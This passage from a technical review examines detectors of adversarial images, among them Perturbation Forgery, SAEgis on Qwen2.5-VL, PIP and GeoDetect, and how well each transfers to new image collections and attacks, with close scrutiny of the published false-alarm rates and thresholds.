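The detector trained on CIFAR-10 was 83.0% accurate on SVHN. If it was less accurate than the detector trained on SVHN only because it raised more false alarms, as happened when Chao Wang's group moved detectors from Multi-PIE to MEDS, its false-positive rate would be about 23%. The highest rate consistent with its accuracy is 34%. If false alarms did cause the drop, a new threshold might remove many of them, but no one has published the scores needed to check.

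A rise in false alarms would not be surprising, because AED-PADA trains on varied perturbations from ten attacks, but all its clean images come from one dataset.

It is also unclear whether training on several attacks helped with the change of dataset, because Peng and colleagues didn't report how the multi-attack detectors did on a new dataset. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, training on the same chosen attacks raised the steganalysis detector's accuracy from 84.5% to 93.4% but reduced the sentiment-analysis detector's from 86.2% to 67.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute such losses partly to smaller training sets and partly to a poor fit between some detector designs and the chosen attacks.

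### Training on forged noise

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, by Qian Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), trains the detector on synthetic noise, using a real attack only as a starting point. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025.

The researchers first run FGSM on 1,000 images and subtract each original from its attacked version, which leaves the noise. They fit a Gaussian distribution to it, with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. For each training batch $i$, they then shift the distribution at random:

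$$\mu_i = \hat\mu + \alpha_i m_i, \qquad \Sigma_i = \hat\Sigma + \beta_i V_i .$$

The vector $m_i$ and matrix $V_i$ are random, and the random numbers $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ control how far the distribution moves. A sample $\eta$ from the shifted distribution turns a clean image $x$ into a forged adversarial one:

$$\hat{x} = x + \eta \otimes M(x).$$

The mask $M(x)$ keeps the noise only where the image has sharp edges within its most prominent regions, and $\otimes$ multiplies the mask and the noise pixel by pixel. Half of the images in each batch receive forged noise, and Xception, a convolutional network, learns to distinguish them from the untouched half.

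The mask is there because attacks that use generative models tend to put their changes in detailed, prominent areas. Without the edge-finding step, the detector's AUC against one diffusion-based attack fell from 0.922 to 0.523.

Qian Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. Under their assumptions, the noise distributions of all attacks with the same perturbation limit lie within some distance of FGSM's, so enough random shifts will cover them all. However, harmless grain of the same size could lie just as close, so the theorem doesn't imply that the detector will accept a grainy scan.

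The detector had high AUCs on both general and face datasets.

| Test images | Attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes | five gradient-based and three adaptive attacks | 0.986–0.994 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | five attacks using generative models | 0.922–0.988 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | TIPIM | 0.989 |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | stickers, glasses and masks | over 0.999 |
| Makeup (faces) | Adv-Makeup | 0.976 |
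| CelebA-HQ (faces) | AMT-GAN | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | five attacks aimed at both classifier and detector | 0.902–0.918 |

The near-perfect scores were for detecting plainly visible stickers, glasses and masks rather than faint perturbations. The CIFAR-10 result is more impressive, since many detectors fail against an attacker who has access to them.

### No detector crossed from general images to faces

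The results don't include a detector trained only on general photographs and then tested on faces. According to the paper, the researchers trained Xception on all of the datasets and produced 1,000 noise images for each. This could mean a separate network for each dataset or one network for all of them, but either way the detector tested on faces had also been trained on faces. The experiment shows that the training method works on faces, but it doesn't test whether a detector trained on other images transfers to them.

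The group's earlier face detector has the same limitation. *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) calls its method "domain-agnostic" after reporting AUCs of 94.4 to 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3 to 99.3% on ImageNet. Those tests applied the method's artificial perturbations to the general datasets, so they too seem to test the training method rather than whether a trained detector transfers.

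Research on faces had already shown why detectors need to be trained on varied perturbations. *FaceGuard* (2020) reports that leading detectors trained on gradient-based attacks lost much of their accuracy on attacks produced by trained networks, and vice versa. Its own detector, trained without ready-made attacks, outscored those detectors on three face datasets.

For the owner of a specialised collection, Perturbation Forgery may be more useful as an easy way to train a new detector than as a way to avoid training one. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.828 when the researchers estimated the noise from 100 images, 0.937 with 250, 0.987 with 500 and 0.997 with 1,000. The AUC stayed above 0.99 whichever attack they started from. But these image counts cover only the noise estimate. Xception also needs clean images to learn from, and the researchers didn't test how many it needs. That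 number may be the main obstacle for a collection of a few hundred scans.

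## Detectors built on general-purpose pre-trained networks

A few hundred scans are too few to train a large network, but an engineer can take one already trained on millions of varied images, keep its weights fixed or nearly fixed, and train only a small detector on its activations. Because the network's features cover many kinds of picture, clean images from a new collection should produce less unusual activations than they would in a network trained only on CIFAR-10. However, these networks learn to represent what an image depicts, so the detector may learn the subject of its clean training images along with the traces of the attack, and then flag clean images of other subjects as adversarial.

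*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, from May 2026, tests the idea by transferring a detector from ordinary photographs to medical images and vice versa. The detector, SAEgis, protects the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The attacks alter an image so that this model, which is not a classifier with fixed classes, describes something other than what the image shows.

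### How SAEgis scores an image

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. The researchers inserted autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which at most 64 are active for any one image token, the model's representation of a small part of the image. The researchers trained each autoencoder on 500,000 samples from FineVision, a general dataset of images and text, and used no adversarial images at this stage.

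The next step is to find the features that respond to attacks. Let $a_{i,t}(x)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ of image $x$, and let $n_i(x)$ be the number of tokens on which the feature is active. The feature's score is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1+n_i(x)\big).$$

A feature with a peak activation of 2 scores 5.5 if it is active on 15 tokens and 11.1 if it is active on 255. Because the score only doubles when the active area grows seventeenfold, features that respond everywhere don't displace those that respond strongly in one spot. The researchers subtract each feature's average score on clean images from its average on attacked images and keep the 256 features with the largest differences.

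To screen a new image, SAEgis counts how many of these 256 features are active on each token and averages the count over the set of tokens $T$:

$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf 1\big(a_{i,t}(x)>0\big).$$

The detector flags an image if $N(x)$ is above the 98th percentile of the values for 100 clean images, which should give a false-positive rate of about 2%. The researchers also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a score, but it hardly differed between clean and attacked images.

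The single-layer version of SAEgis takes its features from the projection layer, which passes image information to the language model. The ensemble averages $N(x)$ over that layer and two early blocks of the vision encoder. The researchers chose these three places, and the number of features, in preliminary tests of transfer between the NIPS17 and medical-image datasets under one of the three attacks. If those tests used the final test images, the results for that pair of datasets may slightly overstate the detector's performance.

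SAEgis was compared with two other detectors that use the same model. The dense baseline omits the autoencoder and averages the raw activations of clean and attacked images separately, then labels a new image by its similarity to each average. PIP, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues published in 2024, prompts the model with a question unrelated to the image and passes the resulting attention patterns to an SVM.

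### Moving between photographs and medical images

NIPS17 and LLaVA-Instruct-150K (LLaVA) contain ordinary photographs, and the third dataset contains medical images. Each dataset provides 800 clean and 100 attacked images for choosing features, another 100 clean images for setting thresholds, and 100 clean and 100 attacked images for testing. The three attacks are SSA-CWA and the newer, stronger M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

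Each pair of numbers in the table shows how many of every 100 attacked images the detector caught, then how many of every 100 clean images it wrongly flagged. The second number is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Source to target | Attack | SAEgis ensemble, precision (%) | SAEgis ensemble | SAEgis, one layer | Dense ensemble | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 to medical | SSA-CWA | 98.9 | 93 / 1 | 90 / 16 | 100 / 8 | 90 / 2 |
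| | M-Attack | 98.9 | 90 / 1 | 80 / 2 | 99 / 8 | 88 / 2 |
| | FOA-Attack | 98.9 | 92 / 1 | 82 / 1 | 100 / 4 | 84 / 2 |
| LLaVA to medical | SSA-CWA | 88.1 | 97 / 13 | 92 / 41 | 100 / 67 | 89 / 2 |
| | M-Attack | 96.8 | 91 / 3 | 66 / 1 | 100 / 48 | 86 / 2 |
| | FOA-Attack | 97.8 | 93 / 2 | 72 / 1 | 100 / 43 | 83 / 2 |
| Medical to NIPS17 | SSA-CWA | 97.0 | 100 / 3 | 87 / 1 | 100 / 20 | 91 / 2 |
| | M-Attack | 84.0 | 100 / 19 | 94 / 2 | 100 / 77 | 57 / 2 |
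| | FOA-Attack | 81.9 | 100 / 22 | 98 / 5 | 100 / 78 | 67 / 2 |
| Medical to LLaVA | SSA-CWA | 98.0 | 100 / 2 | 78 / 0 | 100 / 25 | 48 / 2 |
| | M-Attack | 90.8 | 99 / 10 | 90 / 8 | 100 / 95 | 34 / 2 |
| | FOA-Attack | 86.0 | 99 / 16 | 95 / 12 | 100 / 96 | 28 / 2 |

The SAEgis ensemble had precision and recall of at least 90% in eight of the twelve tests. On average it detected 96% of attacks and flagged about 8% of clean images, four times the intended rate.

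The dense ensemble caught nearly 100% of adversarial images but raised far more false alarms. Its average precision fell from 97.6% when the source and target datasets were the same to 71.4% when they differed. Over the twelve tests, it flagged an average of 47% of clean images. The single-layer dense baseline did worse. When trained on medical images attacked with M-Attack or FOA-Attack, it flagged every clean LLaVA photograph.

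SAEgis may transfer better because its chosen features depend less on what the image shows. When the researchers chose the 256 features separately on each of three datasets, a substantial share were the same on all three for every attack. A poor choice of features can still cause many false alarms. With features chosen on LLaVA, the single-layer version flagged 41 of the 100 clean medical images when the training attack was SSA-CWA, but 1 when it was M-Attack.

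### Where the thresholds came from

The researchers don't state whether the 100 clean images used to set the threshold came from the source or the target. The images probably came from the source, because the researchers attribute some errors to clean test images that score differently from the threshold images. Also, if the threshold had been set for a 2% false-alarm rate on 100 clean target images, 22 or 41 false alarms on another 100 would be almost impossible. The SAEgis results therefore measure transfer without any adaptation to the target.

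PIP flagged exactly 2 of the 100 clean images in all twelve cross-dataset tests and in every same-dataset test. Even if its true false-positive rate were 2%, a single test would flag exactly 2 images only about 27% of the time. The researchers most likely set PIP's threshold on the clean test images, though they don't describe doing so. PIP would then have used images from the target dataset, which SAEgis did not. In that case, its low recall on photographs after training on medical images, down to 28%, would mean that its scores for clean and attacked images overlap.

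The dense ensemble almost never missed an attack, so its scores for clean and attacked images may not overlap. Its errors resemble those of Chao Wang's Multi-PIE detector on ImageNet, and resetting the threshold on clean target images might remove many of them. Without AUCs or a test with new thresholds, it is unclear how much of SAEgis's advantage would remain for an engineer who has clean target images.

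### The transfer gap for medical images

The study is unusually well suited to measuring the transfer gap because the transferred detectors and those trained on the target had the same number of training images. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the three attacks. A negative gap means the transferred detector did better.

| Detector | NIPS17 to medical | LLaVA to medical | Medical to NIPS17 | Medical to LLaVA |
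|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis ensemble | −1.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 2.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Dense ensemble | 1.0 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 33.5 |
| PIP | 2.2 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 30.0 |

On medical images, the SAEgis ensemble trained on photographs was as accurate as the one trained on medical images. This is the most encouraging published result for moving a detector from general photographs to a medical collection, but the ensemble trained on medical images is a fairly weak baseline. It averaged 93.8% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for the equivalent dense ensemble. Many detectors trained on a single medical collection scored higher than either, though against different attacks.

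The SAEgis ensemble, the dense ensemble and PIP transferred more easily from photographs to medical images than in the other direction, as the argument about varied training data predicts. The single-layer version of SAEgis did not. It also beat the SAEgis ensemble when moving from medical images to NIPS17 under the two newer attacks, with 2 and 5 false alarms instead of 19 and 22. The early vision blocks respond to edges and fine texture, so ordinary photographs may activate features there that rarely respond to clean medical images.

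When trained on NIPS17, the dense ensemble transferred well to medical images, with slightly higher accuracy than SAEgis, but it did not transfer well when trained on LLaVA. Both training sets contain ordinary photographs, so the choice of general dataset can matter as much as the choice of detector. Every published test uses the medical images as source or target, so there are no results for transfer between NIPS17 and LLaVA to compare.

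All these figures rest on small samples. Two false alarms among 100 clean images are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, and 22 false alarms are compatible with a rate from 14% to 31%. The −1.5-point gap amounts to about 3 images in each 200-image test. The tests also overlap, because the same 100 clean images from each dataset are used for all three attacks, and M-Attack and FOA-Attack activate nearly the same features.

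All three datasets were public before Qwen2.5-VL appeared in 2025, so the model may have trained on some of their images. If it did, good transfer could partly reflect its having already seen the target images, an advantage the detector would not have on an unpublished collection.

### What a new attack changes

In other experiments, the researchers kept the dataset the same, chose the features using SSA-CWA, and tested on the two newer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The table gives recall in percent for M-Attack. Recall for FOA-Attack differs by at most 7 percentage points. No detector flagged more than 4 of the 100 clean images.

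| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, projection layer | 35 | 58 | 30 |
| SAEgis, first vision block | 91 | 98 | 83 |
| SAEgis ensemble | 99 | 99 | 90 |
| Dense, projection layer | 4 | 35 | 88 |
| Dense ensemble | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| PIP | 71 | 93 | 90 |

The projection layer worked well enough when the dataset changed but poorly when the attack changed. The researchers suggest that different attacks shift the image's overall meaning in different directions, which alters the projection layer's features, while the fine pixel-level traces in the first vision block stay more consistent. Even so, adding the projection layer to the first vision block raised recall on medical images from 83% to 90%. Adding the remaining block removed only one more false alarm.

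The dense ensemble matched SAEgis on new attacks, so the autoencoder's advantage appears only when the dataset changes.

The researchers plot three failures of the single-layer version, which show the shifted and overlapping scores described earlier. When the detector moved from LLaVA to medical images with SSA-CWA, clean scores rose above the threshold and caused the 41 false alarms. With M-Attack and the same change of dataset, scores fell and the threshold was too high, so recall dropped to 66%. A new threshold could help in both cases. When the attack changed on NIPS17, clean and attacked scores overlapped too much for any threshold to work.

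None of the published tests changes both the dataset and the attack at once. The number of attacked training images may also matter. When trained on 10 attacked medical images instead of 100, the single-layer version had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80% on NIPS17. That is only moderately good, because flagging every image in a balanced test gives an F1 of 67%.

All the results come from one small model. The researchers avoided the newer Qwen3-VL because it feeds image information into several layers of its language model, which would make each layer's effect harder to study. Engineers protecting such a model would need to train new autoencoders and choose the layers again.

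### Other detectors that learn from attacked images

Three other recent detectors in this family also learn from attacked images. In their papers, none is tested on a new image collection, and only two are tested on new attacks. The detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, from April 2025, adds a small trainable network to CLIP's image encoder and learns its text prompts as numerical vectors. It trains 0.59 million weights, compared with 11.18 million for an ordinary ResNet-18 detector. "Universal" in the title refers to attacks, since all the training and test images are CelebA faces. When trained on all eight attacks, the detector was 99.8% to 99.9% accurate on each.

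Those accuracies are less informative than they look because, judging from them and the macro-F1 scores, only about 7% of the test images were clean. A program that flagged every image would have been about 93% accurate. Most of the errors seem to be missed attacks. The detector trained on FGSM, which had a macro-F1 of 84.4% on TIPIM, probably caught about 94% of the TIPIM images and raised few false alarms. It is unknown whether it would do so on images other than faces.

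*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) keeps the whole vision-language model fixed. It measures how closely an image matches 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and summarises the pattern in 43 numbers for a small neural network. Some of these numbers measure how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. In one test on CIFAR-10, these stability measures raised recall at a 5% false-positive rate from 74% to 88%, and the full set reached 93%.

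This detector transferred between attacks, but each dataset had its own version. Several of the 43 numbers compare an image with the average clean training image, so they would probably change on a new collection. An engineer could recompute those averages from clean target images without retraining the network. The phrases might be a bigger obstacle, because a retinal photograph fits none of the seven categories well.

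Even with a general-purpose network, adversarial examples can be harder to detect on some datasets than on others. A simple baseline in the same paper uses only the vision-language model's confidence in its chosen class. Against PGD, the baseline's AUC was 90% to 94% on CIFAR-10 but 67% to 78% on STL-10, where the attack was somewhat weaker.

The simplest design replaces the last layer of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, do this with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and freeze all the other layers. They report figures only for FGSM and test neither a new attack nor a new dataset. Their validation accuracies, rounded to one decimal place, are all 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0, which would fit a validation set of only three images. In most of the first ten rounds of training, accuracy is 0.7 and average recall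 over the two classes is 0.5, as happens when a detector gives every image the same answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether ImageNet features are enough for detection.

### Detectors that compare an image with clean ones

A detector can also use the borrowed network to measure how far an image lies from a set of clean images. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, do this with the embeddings of vision-language models, using the distance to the nearest clean images, LID, kernel density or Mahalanobis distance. They argue that these models pack clean images into relatively few directions of the embedding space, and that attacks push images away from them. If $z$ is a clean image's embedding, $z'$ its attacked version and $u$ another random clean image, they expect

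$$\mathbb E\,\lVert z'-u\rVert > \mathbb E\,\lVert z-u\rVert .$$

The same property could cause false alarms after a transfer, because a clean X-ray may also lie far from all the clean reference images if those are ordinary photographs. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues assume that the defender has clean data from the collection in use, and they set the thresholds on part of the data that also supplies the test images. Moving the detector to another collection would therefore require at least replacing the reference images and resetting the thresholds.

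Distance scores may also be easy to evade. The response-profile paper tested four of them against attackers who took the detector into account. Their average AUCs were 65% to 75%, while the response-profile detector averaged 79% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on STL-10. That detector's AUC against PGD on CIFAR-10 was almost 99% when the attacker ignored it.

Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trains ten small "student" networks to reproduce the features that a ResNet-18 "teacher" computes from clean images. The detector scores how much the students' outputs differ from the teacher's and from one another, and flags images whose score exceeds a threshold. The score crossed the threshold at very small perturbations on MNIST and SVHN, but only between about 8/255 and 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rojas trained separate students for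 each dataset and concludes that each dataset needs its own threshold. On an unfamiliar collection, the students would probably reproduce the teacher's features badly even for clean images. Retraining them would require clean images but no attacked ones.

The CLIP-based detector of Krakover and colleagues needs only 200 clean images from the new collection, which determine the weights of its ten phrases. The weights follow the direction in which the clean images' phrase scores vary most, but an attack may move the scores in a different direction. Average AUCs over seven attacks were 92% to 93% for three of the attacked classifiers and 85% for the fourth. C&W and DeepFool were the hardest to detect, with AUCs of 63% to 86%, because their perturbations follow the edges in the image and look less like noise.

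Krakover and colleagues don't separate these results by dataset, so it isn't clear how well the detector worked on the specialised road-surface photographs. The seven AUCs for the classifier DeiT-Small also appear in another table for Tiny ImageNet, so at least those figures come from that dataset. They also chose the phrases by hand using validation images, and the choice matters a great deal. The phrase "An image with noise" distinguished clean images from attacked ones, but "A noisy image" hardly did.
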